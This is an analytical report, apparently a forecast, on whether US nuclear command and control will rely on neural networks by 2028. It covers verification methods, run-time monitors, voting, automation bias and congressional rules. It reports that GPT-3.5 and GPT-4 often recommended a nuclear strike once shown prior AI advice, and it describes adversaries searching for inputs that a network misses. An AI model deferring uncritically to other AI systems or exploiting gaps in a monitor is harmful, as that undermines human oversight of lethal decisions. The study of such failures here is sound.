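This kind of defence is becoming more important. In *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024), Hays and Mineiro warn that replacing analogue equipment with digital networks gives attackers more ways in. Cortino and Murphy add that a country could mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack on part of its nuclear command system for an attack on its nuclear capabilities, and might blame the wrong country.

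The list that Wehsener and colleagues published includes anti-jamming, which protects the radio signal that carries an order, but not intrusion detection, which protects the computers that handle it. If STRATCOM announced that a neural network was guarding all its nuclear command computers against hackers, that alone would not be enough to answer this report's question yes.

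## Checking a neural network against a legacy system

The forecasters found neural networks plausible in trajectory planning and de-noising because an older system could run alongside them and verify the results. The four main ways to check a network are to run it beside the old system without acting on its output, have a simpler program accept or reject each output, let several systems vote, or ask people to review the results. All four work better when there is a right answer to compare with. A physics model can show where a missile on a proposed path would land, but nobody has the right answer for a noisy radar picture of a real attack or a ranked list of nuclear targets.

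### Shadow running

Before anyone acts on a neural network's output, engineers can run the network in shadow mode alongside the legacy system and compare the two outputs to learn how often the network fails. A record with no failures is weaker evidence of the network's reliability than it appears.

Suppose the network fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of at least one failure in n trials is

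1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1991) apply this formula to software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

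Three million trials are easy to get for ballistic trajectories. At two seconds per path, 64 processor cores can compute that many reference answers in about 26 hours. A submarine's receiver also provides many trials, since a broadcast at 50 bits per second carries three million bits in under 17 hours. But lightning garbles neighbouring bits together, so there are fewer independent trials than bits.

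A warning filter can be tested on many harmless events but far fewer missile launches. If satellites detect a million harmless events a year, three years of shadow running could show that the network almost never mistakes one for a missile. If they detect 1,000 real launches a year, it would take 3,000 years to show that the network misses fewer than one in a million. Eighteen months without a miss would show only that it misses fewer than one launch in 500, and those launches would probably not include a large attack.

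Target ranking has no failures to count. Engineers can log how often officers reorder the network's list, but that only measures agreement.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, concluded that testing cannot establish the reliability needed for life-critical software, in which they include programs that arm nuclear warheads. A system that just meets a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour missions would run for over a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

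Fixing the network after each failure doesn't solve this, because a retrained network is a new program and its count of clean trials restarts at zero. Engineers can try to extrapolate from the pace of earlier fixes, as Butler and Finelli did for a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% over six versions. They estimated that programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours, and that finding the last one would take 42 years even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use.

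Simulation provides more trials, but only of situations that someone thought to simulate. Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, says no current model can capture all of nuclear command and control in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

Shadow running alone doesn't count towards the 2022 question, so its length affects the forecast. An eighteen-month run that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028, five months after the deadline.

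### Aircraft networks that replaced a table

The best-studied attempt to replace a legacy system with neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance, direction and heading of an intruding aircraft, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they are at similar heights, and its own previous advice. It then advises the aircraft to carry on, or to turn gently or sharply to the left or right. Engineers had worked out the best advice for millions of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks, less than 3 MB in total, to imitate the table.

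The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this could not show that the networks were free of faults, because their inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points. Their program, also called Reluplex, looks for a proof instead. Each unit in these networks passes on its input if it is positive ("on") and gives zero otherwise ("off"). If one knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method solves quickly. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of on and off. Reluplex starts without fixing the pattern, corrects units whose values break the rule, and considers the on and off cases separately only for units that need repeated correction. Often it had to do this for only about a tenth of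 the units.

The team wrote ten properties to check, for example that a network advises a sharp right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved most of them, ran out of time on others, and took about 50 hours to prove one for a single network. It also found a case where a network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Another property failed on 35 networks, and the team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. That decision may well have been right, but it means the property did not describe what the engineers wanted.

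Sensible advice at each moment doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because the advice keeps changing as they move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions to starting positions that could lead to them. Even with the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight, their program usually needed less than a minute to find a case in which the networks let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. In one case the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

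Random testing would usually have missed some of these failures. For encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none. By the 3/n rule, a batch with none correctly shows that the failure rate is below two in a million. But a low failure rate offers little protection against an enemy who searches for the failures, as Bak and Tran did. A state planning a nuclear attack could look for flight paths or decoys that a warning network misses, although it would need a copy of the network or a good imitation.

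Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks directly with the table. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of situations where it advised carrying on, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it advised a turn. Most situations need no turn, so an overall average would hide this weakness.

The same team found that the table itself breaks four of the ten properties. Reluplex had proved one of those four for 41 of the 45 networks. So when a network and a legacy system disagree, the error may be in the legacy system.

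Boniol and colleagues also compressed each 944 MB part of the table to less than 3 MB without a neural network, while keeping the advice for every stored situation the same. Their version drops the scores behind the advice, so it can handle only one intruder at a time. The engineers had used neural networks to save memory, but turned out not to need them for a single intruder.

Proof methods have improved since 2017, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Their competition still tests verification programs on the ACAS Xu networks, alongside image classifiers. A program loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, so the organisers evidently take seriously the risk that a verifier is mistaken.

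A proof also needs a precisely stated property. "Never erase a missile" is hard to express as limits on the brightness of each pixel. Engineers could try to prove something narrower, such as that no small change to one recorded launch would make the network erase it. Katz and colleagues ran this kind of test on one ACAS Xu network in five situations. In two of them, changing the inputs by 0.05 on the network's scale was enough to alter the advice. A similar test of a warning network would cover only pictures close to the recorded ones, so it would give little assurance about a new type of missile.

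### A monitor with a fallback

A run-time monitor checks each output as it arrives and switches to a fallback if the check fails. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one for two simplified relatives of ACAS Xu, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the trained networks on every situation in the original tables and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. The program checks the stored exceptions first and runs the network only if the situation isn't there.

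The networks were right in 99.65% of situations for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. The turning system takes up about 5 MB, including its exceptions. The climbing system takes up 223 MB, 99% of it for exceptions. The combined system always gives the table's answer for situations in the table, and it rounds any situation in between to the nearest one in the table.

This method needs a complete list of right answers, which nuclear command mostly lacks. Trajectory planning comes closest to having one. A monitor could run each proposed path through a physics model and reject it if it misses the aim point by too much or overheats the vehicle. A conventional optimiser would then replan the rejected paths from scratch. Suppose the network and the check take one second together and the optimiser takes 18.8 seconds, as in the Rocket Force university's glider study. If the monitor rejects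 5% of paths, the average time is 1 + 0.05 × 18.8 = 1.94 seconds, almost ten times as fast as the optimiser alone. If it rejects half of them, the average is 10.4 seconds, less than twice as fast.

The monitor can show that a path is acceptable, but not that it is the best one. If the physics model contains an error, the monitor will approve paths with the same error.

When a network cleans a signal, a monitor can check what was removed by subtracting the network's output from the original recording, which should leave only noise. If the old filter finds a missile-like streak in this remainder, the network has probably erased a real signal, and the monitor can pass on the old filter's picture instead. In the earlier example, a missile added a steady 20 units to noise of 10. If the network erased it, averaging 16 pictures of the remainder would show the missile at eight times the typical noise.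 But if a missile was too faint for the old filter to find in the original recording, the filter won't find it in the remainder either. The monitor therefore protects the old level of performance but can't be used to confirm any improvement.

Radio messages are easier to check because the sender can add a short value computed from the message. The receiver computes the value again from the message it decoded and compares the two. With a 32-bit value, a randomly garbled message would pass about once in 4.3 billion times. A submarine could therefore run a neural receiver and a standard one side by side and accept whichever output passes.

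A monitor could enforce written rules on target ranking, for example by rejecting a plan that includes a prohibited site or uses more weapons than exist, but it could not check whether the targets were ranked in the right order.

### Voting between systems

A second system helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 trials. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same trial once in a million trials. If a tenth of each system's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together once in 10,000 trials, 100 times as often.

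Butler and Finelli considered three programs that each fail on one input in a million, run once a second and decide by majority vote. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be from zero to about 1%. To narrow the range, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as much testing as the vote was supposed to save.

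In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for the same task without discussing it with each other. The task was a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections, decides whether they come from a threat, and signals whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then went through a million random ones.

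Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But eight of them failed together on some inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which probably explains some of the shared mistakes.

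*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of them failed on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

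Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a trio would have failed on fewer than one input in a million on average.

Training can give a neural network the same failures as a hand-written program, even though the two work very differently. Several of the trajectory networks learned from a conventional program's answers, so they will have learned any mistakes in that program's physics. A warning network would also learn the old filter's mistakes if engineers used the filter to label its training data.

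With only two systems, engineers also have to decide in advance what happens when the systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two cases from transport. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the flaps and slats, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much, because the crew can land safely without it. On Swedish railways, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree. A missile warning system has no comparably safe default, because holding back a real warning could prevent a response and passing on a false one could start a war.

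Suppose a neural network and an old filter each miss one missile in 1,000 and mistake one harmless event in 1,000 for a missile, with independent errors. If an alert requires both to agree, as the two-sensor rule requires of sensors, false alarms fall to one in a million but misses double to about two in 1,000. If either one can trigger an alert, misses fall to one in a million but false alarms double. A majority vote of three such systems would reduce both to about three in a million, but would require building and maintaining a third system.

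Voting is a weak check on target ranking, because two planners can sensibly put the same targets in a different order. Two rankings might also match closely only because both programs used the same values for the targets.

### Review by people

Human review is the main check for outputs that no program can verify, such as a target ranking. Its weakness is automation bias, which Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* measured in a 113-person experiment for an undergraduate thesis.

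Each participant faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI, but Tao had written the results in advance. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators didn't look alarming, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

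In that last crisis, 3 of the 34 people without AI advice launched (8.8%), compared with 11 of the 35 who had only seen the AI do well (31.4%) and 4 of the 44 who had seen it make one glaring mistake (9.1%). The main finding therefore rests on about eight extra launches.

Most participants (68%) said they had no significant relevant expertise. No group got the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may come from trust in confident advice from any source. Real commanders would probably take much more care before using a nuclear weapon, but they would also be under far more stress and might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four rounds.

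Even a weaker effect would matter. Suppose a network makes one error in 1,000 and a careful reviewer catches nine errors out of ten, so that one in 10,000 gets through. If three reviewers in ten accept whatever the network produces and the rest are careful, 3.7 in 10,000 get through. As with two programs, the check loses much of its value when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the network.

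Results from Tao's third group suggest that letting operators see the system fail is a simple remedy. Shadow running would supply real errors for this training. Putting deliberate errors into a live system would be much riskier, as the 1979 incident with NORAD's training tape showed.

A second AI isn't necessarily a better reviewer. Tao gave the same test to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each model in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the final crisis. With advice from an AI that had always done well, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Both models are far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

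### Nuclear certification

The US Department of Defense has four public safety standards for nuclear weapon systems. They require measures to prevent nuclear explosions in accidents, deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, and inadvertent arming or launch, and to keep weapons secure. These standards serve the "never" half of the always/never requirement. Certification can also cover the "always" half, as it did for the current infrared warning satellites.

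None of this rules out neural networks, but certifiers want evidence about very rare failures, and testing is a poor way to get it.

Civil aviation regulators have published more about how a network might qualify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants developers to set measurable limits on how badly a network can perform on new inputs and to verify it against a written specification. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers have shown that networks can satisfy the existing certification process for some applications, but only up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. Christensen's team argues that a store of exceptions would meet the European objectives however poor the network is, because the store corrects every error.

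A nuclear certifier might accept a similar argument for a trajectory network if a physics model checked every path. There is no comparable argument for de-noising, because nobody can list in advance the attack pictures a network would get wrong. An officer's approval may be enough for a target ranking, since officers have always been responsible for the target list. If so, ranking could be easier to certify than de-noising even though its output is harder to check.

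### When is a checked network essential?

Wehsener and colleagues' criteria allow a legacy system to verify the network but also require the network to be essential. These conditions seem to conflict, because a legacy system that can verify every output can apparently do the job alone.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check but may take an hour to solve. Similarly, a network could be essential for producing glider paths quickly even if the legacy software verified each one. This doesn't work for ballistic missiles, because checking a path takes nearly as much calculation as producing it.

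The legacy system may also be too large to run where the military needs it. The full ACAS Xu table is a perfect check on the networks, but it takes up too much memory for an aircraft. A satellite with a small onboard computer could face the same problem. STRATCOM's headquarters does not have this problem because it can add more computers.

De-noising is harder to check against an old system. Suppose an old filter detects 990 of 1,000 launches, and a network detects the same 990 and eight more. If the military passes on only the tracks that the old filter confirms, it gets 990 and the network adds nothing. If it passes on all 998, the old filter has not verified the extra eight, which are the only reason to install the network. The forecasters' argument about parallel verification is therefore much stronger for glider trajectories than for de-noising. The sensible compromise would be to mark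 the extra eight as unconfirmed and point another sensor at them.

A judge can best decide whether a network is essential by asking whether the function runs through it, even if the network has a fallback. Asking instead whether the function would suffer if somebody switched the network off would exclude a network whose output must always match the old filter's, and the criteria seem meant to include such a network.

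The answer can also change over time. A warning centre might at first prefer the old filter whenever the two disagree, then reverse the rule after finding that the network is nearly always right. Once the engineers who understand the old filter have retired, the centre may stop maintaining it. The network would then be essential by any definition, but it might be impossible to say whether it became so before 2028.

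## The United States: plans, limits and public evidence

Since 2024, STRATCOM's commanders have gone from exploring AI for NC3 to describing it as part of their work. None has publicly named a neural network that a nuclear function depends on. No federal law in force appears to forbid using one in any of the eight functions on the 2022 list, so the main obstacles are old equipment, certification and a deadline less than thirteen months away.

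### What the commanders said

General Anthony Cotton led STRATCOM from December 2022 to December 2025. At an intelligence conference in autumn 2024, he said the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to help modernise NC3, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He expected AI to improve decision-making but said it must never make the decisions. He suggested using it to automate data collection and share data faster with allies. He also asked for research on the risks, including "indirect integration", in which AI affects nuclear decisions without being part of the nuclear system.

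Cotton was more definite in March 2025, when he told the Senate that STRATCOM "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making. In the same passage, which Hays quotes, he said there were opportunities "to bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that little adoption had happened by then. He also said that STRATCOM needed data scientists with AI expertise, and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification, to use AI fully. The command was therefore probably not yet relying heavily on neural networks.

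Admiral Richard Correll replaced Cotton in December 2025. In his annual posture statement to Congress, dated 17 March 2026, he called AI and machine learning "integral" to STRATCOM's mission and named NC3 modernisation as an area in which to use them. No earlier public statement from the command went as far.

His later speeches offer less evidence than their headlines suggest. At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026, he said the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and also integrating AI and autonomous systems (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*). He listed these as separate items, so the remark is not evidence that AI is being built into NC3. At another conference that month, he said AI in future conflict "already is" present. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* shows that he was talking about conflict in general, including AI-made propaganda and enemies who use AI to speed up cyberattacks and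 targeting.

The official statements leave out the kind of model, the job it does, and whether anything would stop working without it. STRATCOM also has nearly 41,000 military, civilian and contract staff, according to Cotton's 2025 testimony, and its work includes conventional strikes. AI could be integral to its mission through intelligence summaries, maintenance schedules and office work, even if none of the eight functions used a neural network.

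The United States has made no public statement that could settle its half of the question, such as one saying that missile warning crews now rely on a neural network to remove background from infrared data. The Space Force's announcement about FORGE, the new missile-warning software, did not describe its algorithms. STRATCOM has discussed AI without naming a system that uses it.

Commanders also have reasons to sound enthusiastic. A posture statement supports requests for money and staff, and Cotton said in 2024 that adversaries must know the American system cannot be defeated. The shift from "exploring" to "integral" probably reflects real activity, but it is weak evidence of what crews use.

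### Who could install a network

STRATCOM's commander officially leads the whole NC3 enterprise and has an NC3 Enterprise Center to coordinate it, but Hays writes that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations. The Space Force buys the missile-warning software, and the Air Force's budget has paid for modernising the nuclear planning software. A STRATCOM commander who wants a neural network in a radar therefore cannot simply order it. A service could also accept an improved filter that no STRATCOM commander mentions in a speech. This second possibility matters more for the 2022 question, because de-noising is the sort of job that a contractor improves in a routine software update.

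After Correll took command, STRATCOM's Enterprise Center set out to create the NC3 Innovation Alliance. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* says it is open to businesses, universities and other research bodies outside the federal government that have "innovative technologies". Members join through a cooperative research and development agreement. Under American law, the government can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but cannot pay the partner. The alliance could help a company test a learned receiver on a realistic problem, but the company would still need a contract from one of the services before any crew could use the receiver. An idea that enters the alliance now is very unlikely to be in service by the end of 2027.

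Two other projects are closer to the warning system. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans in September 2026 for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The unit's prototypes usually take one to two years, so even a quick one would be finished close to the 2028 deadline and would still need certification.

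In the other, older project, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the Space Force, which counts as de-noising if the term is read broadly. According to Agahi, the software uses information such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

The software may not use a neural network, though. An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, 11 km up, while an intercontinental missile reaches about 7 km per second and climbs far above the atmosphere, so two hand-written thresholds, for speed and height, would tell them apart. Satellites are harder to tell from missiles because they move at similar speeds and heights, but a decision tree, which learns a series of thresholds from examples, can handle a few measurements like these very well. Neural networks have their biggest advantage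 on raw images and signals, where nobody knows in advance what to measure. A network is more plausible if the software works out an object's shape from raw sensor data.

Agahi also suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and recognise when a warning comes from faulty equipment. This might have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. It would be a good use of a neural network, since crews could check a suspect machine without relying on the network to assess the attack. This use is hard to fit into the 2022 list because the network would be detecting faulty equipment rather than cleaning the signal.

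The New Republic used government documents and contracting records to argue that the kind of AI used against Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main concern is "left of launch" work, predicting that an enemy is about to fire and disabling its missiles first. This could be more dangerous than anything on the 2022 list, since a wrong prediction could prompt an attack on a country that had no plan to fire. But the list has no category for predicting attacks, and much of the work would belong to intelligence agencies and conventional forces rather than NC3. OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the nuclear weapons laboratories is also outside NC3.

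Budget documents would reveal a large programme to put AI into NC3, and the public ones show none, but they would probably not reveal a small network such as a filter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a request of $4.6 billion for the new Sentinel missile in fiscal 2027, about 60 times the $75.2 million requested a year earlier for STRATCOM's planning software. Training a small network to give a trajectory optimiser its first guess might take a few engineers a year, which would be too small to notice in either figure.

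### What could arrive before 2028

Most of the new hardware will come too late to put a neural network into service by the end of 2027. The Air Force awarded Sierra Nevada Corporation a $13 billion contract in 2024 to replace its flying command posts, and the work runs to 2036. Boeing won the contract for the next nuclear communications satellites in 2025, with the first delivery due in 2031.

That leaves new software on existing equipment. The best candidate is FORGE, which is due to join the national missile watch by early 2027. STRATCOM's planning software is another, because its developers can add features in successive versions. A navy could also update the software in some radio receivers, though many older ones would need new hardware first.

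Old equipment limits US plans to use AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that workshop attendees thought much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations right away. Attendees with government experience added that digitizing the old systems is already hard without adding AI. These limits apply less to a satellite ground station with newly installed software than to a Cold War launch control centre.

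Contractors also expect to go slowly. Chris Adams, who runs Northrop Grumman's strategic space business, compared the modernisation to crossing playground rings, where a child takes hold of the next ring before letting go of the last. For software, this means running the new system alongside the old one for a period before relying on it.

If a contractor delivers a trained filter in January 2027 and the Space Force runs it in shadow mode for nine months, three months remain for certification and acceptance before 2028. Nine months of launches would be limited evidence even if the network missed none of them, and certifiers could reasonably ask for more. Meeting that deadline therefore probably requires a network that was already well into testing by the end of 2026, or one that a service fielded without much announcement.

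Missile defence could have been a faster route for neural networks, since an interceptor needs one more than a warning crew does. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the administration wanted about $17.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, but sought almost all of it through a separate budget bill. The House committee's bill contained less than $400 million. It would also abolish the Space Development Agency, which buys many of the small missile-tracking satellites, and that change is unlikely to bring the satellites' software into service sooner.

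### Human-control policy

Cotton's 2025 statement includes the central commitment of American policy, that a person must stay involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review includes the same commitment. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force gave a narrower version at a conference in 2025, TWZ reported, saying that a human will always make the decision to use the weapon and that this human will be the president. The 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

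The narrower version clearly permits all eight functions. The longer version is less clear because it includes the word "informing". Software that cleans a radar picture is critical to informing the President, and no human can approve each echo it discards, so a strict reading of the policy would forbid it. That reading would also forbid the rule-based filters that the military has used since the Cold War and evidently considers consistent with the policy. In practice, the policy seems to require that people assess the resulting warning, which they could still do if a neural network did the filtering.

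A learned fusion system would violate the policy if it sent a finished assessment straight to the President, bypassing the officers at NORAD. So would an agent that changed a target list without anybody's approval. The answer to the 2022 question could be yes without either arrangement.

The lack of an approval policy may slow adoption more than any of these promises. The Federation of American Scientists found no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI should go in NC3, or for comparing it with other ways to get the same result. A programme manager could therefore propose a neural network, but would not know what evidence would satisfy the people who have to approve it. In a system where officials avoid risk, many managers would choose the old filter. At the 2025 conference that TWZ covered, Colonel Ryan Rose said that robust testing, validation and oversight could reduce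 the risks of AI in NC3, but no public standard yet defines how much testing is enough.

### What Congress has written

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, quoted by Hays, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it names are the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the requirement for positive human actions in carrying out a presidential decision.

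This policy statement is about effects and doesn't prohibit any kind of software. A neural receiver on a submarine, for example, would recover the bits of a message, and the crew would still check that the message was genuine. The section would apply much more directly to a network that judged whether an order was authentic. Attendees at the 2025 workshop discussed using AI to verify identities and signals in communications, but existing cryptographic checks do this with far better guarantees than a neural network could offer, so there is little reason to use one.

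The act for fiscal 2026 created a steering committee on AI policy for the whole department. According to DefenseScoop (2025), its task is to write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence. A small network that cleans radar echoes is much less advanced than existing systems, so the committee's work may never apply to it.

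The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4784, goes further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Armed Services Committee's text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The ban would turn the narrower version of the human-control policy into law. None of the eight functions is a decision to launch. Ranking targets affects where weapons would go, and planning trajectories affects how they would get there, but the President would still decide whether to use them.

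The same text contains broader rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must keep records of "target selection data and logic". It is unclear how far these rules would reach into nuclear planning software. If they covered it, the requirements for human control would favour a network backed by a legacy system, the design the forecasters thought most likely. The record-keeping requirement would be harder to meet, because a program can store the inputs, network version and ranking needed to reproduce a result, but not a reliable reason why the network ranked one launcher above another.

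The committee would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that such systems work against enemies who adapt. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A smaller office might take longer to test a network, or test less and let more networks pass.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting in a separate bill on 2 June 2026. The ban would be the first measure to bar functions on the 2022 list. It would cover selecting, prioritising and optimising targets, and might cover trajectory planning, depending on how the law defined targeting. De-noising, modulation and anti-jamming would remain legal. The Armed Services Committee left the ban out of S. 4784 and approved that bill 18–9, with Gillibrand voting against it.

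The House wrote its own version, which its Armed Services Committee approved on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. According to MeriTalk, it would set up a programme to report and analyse AI failures across the department, and a framework for quickly putting new models onto the department's shared AI platforms. The framework would mainly speed up office and planning tools, because the most sensitive nuclear data are unlikely to sit on those platforms. The full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

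A Senate motion to begin debate on S. 4784 failed 50–46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such motions need 60 votes. By early December, leaders of the two chambers were negotiating a combined package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they might release it within days, and that Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century. Both chambers still had to vote on it. Until the text appears, the public cannot know whether the ban on AI launch decisions survived the negotiations. Whether it did matters a great deal for nuclear policy, but should hardly change a forecast about the eight functions.

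### How far has the work gone?

Expert assessments of American progress appear to conflict. In a 2025 IST study, Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that AI integration was already under way. A Federation of American Scientists report published a month earlier described the American NC3 system as "not ready for rapid AI adoption". Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

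Part of the difference is in what counts as AI. The Federation's report came out of a one-day unclassified workshop in February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. It says that AI is already in parts of NC3 and that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programs with written rules, for instance to fuse data from several command centres for early warning. It says the country is "likely exploring" machine learning and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. So when the attendees agreed that AI was already in NC3, they probably meant mainly rule-based software, which does not count for the 2022 question.

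The size of the system explains more of it. Suppose each of 200 NC3 systems independently had a 1% chance of containing a neural network. The chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A person could then truthfully call integration highly likely even though nearly every individual system was unready. Suppose only 20 of the systems perform a function on the 2022 list, and only one network in five is essential to its function. Each of the 20 then has a 0.2% chance of meeting the criteria, and the chance that at least one does is about 4%. These numbers are invented, and the chances are not really independent, since one contractor or policy could affect many systems. The example shows that IST's judgement can be right without making a yes answer likely.

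Scharre and Depp say the department's priorities for AI are planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some nuclear work continues, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. Similarly, Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that during his time in government, people who worked on nuclear weapons asked why they should take up AI when they already had so many practical problems, including delayed modernisation programmes.

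Small projects can go ahead even when they are a low priority. A large project, such as an AI system that drafts options for the President, needs money, staff and senior support. A better filter in a software update needs much less, and may not appear in a briefing to senior officials. But it still needs certifiers' time, and a cautious certifier has little reason to hurry when no senior official is pushing for it.

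Scharre and Depp's description fits the public evidence best. The commanders' statements are ambitious, but there is no visible programme to put neural networks into nuclear warning or planning, and the existing initiatives are at an early stage. IST's evidence, which relies partly on the laboratory agreements, shows interest more clearly than use. IST was still working on the subject in 2026. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes discussing "emerging findings" with practitioners at the August symposium. The main reason for doubt is that none of these experts could draw publicly on classified information, so they might not be able to tell whether a warning radar used a neural network.

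### The public cases against the criteria

No publicly known case meets all of the 2022 criteria. FORGE comes closest, because public evidence is missing only for its use of a neural network. In the table, "unknown" means that no public source settles the point.

| Case | Neural network? | Part of NC3? | Function on the list? | In use and essential? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based data fusion for early warning | No | Yes | Partly, as de-noising | Yes | Fails: not a neural network |
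| FORGE missile-warning software | Unknown | Yes, once it supports the national missile watch | De-noising | In use for regional warning; national use due by early 2027 | Not shown: no network documented |
| Pathfinder | Unknown; "machine learning" | Disputed | De-noising, for air defence | In use | Not shown: method and NC3 role both unclear |
| Northrop Grumman's false-track software | Unknown; "machine learning" | Possibly | De-noising, on a broad reading | In development in 2024; later use unknown | Not shown |
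| Defense Innovation Unit's data-fusion plan | Unknown; "AI" | Possibly | Unclear, since it combines data to find threats | No, only planned | Fails unless fielded by 2028 |
| STRATCOM's nuclear planning software | Unknown | Yes | Targeting and trajectory planning | In use | Not shown: no network documented |
| Maven | Yes | No evidence of a nuclear role | Target ranking, for conventional strikes | In use for conventional strikes | Not shown: no nuclear dependence |
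| AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Unknown | Yes | No | Work continues; extent unknown | Fails: not on the list |
| "Left of launch" prediction | Unknown | Mostly outside | No | Some forecasting software in use | Fails: not on the list |
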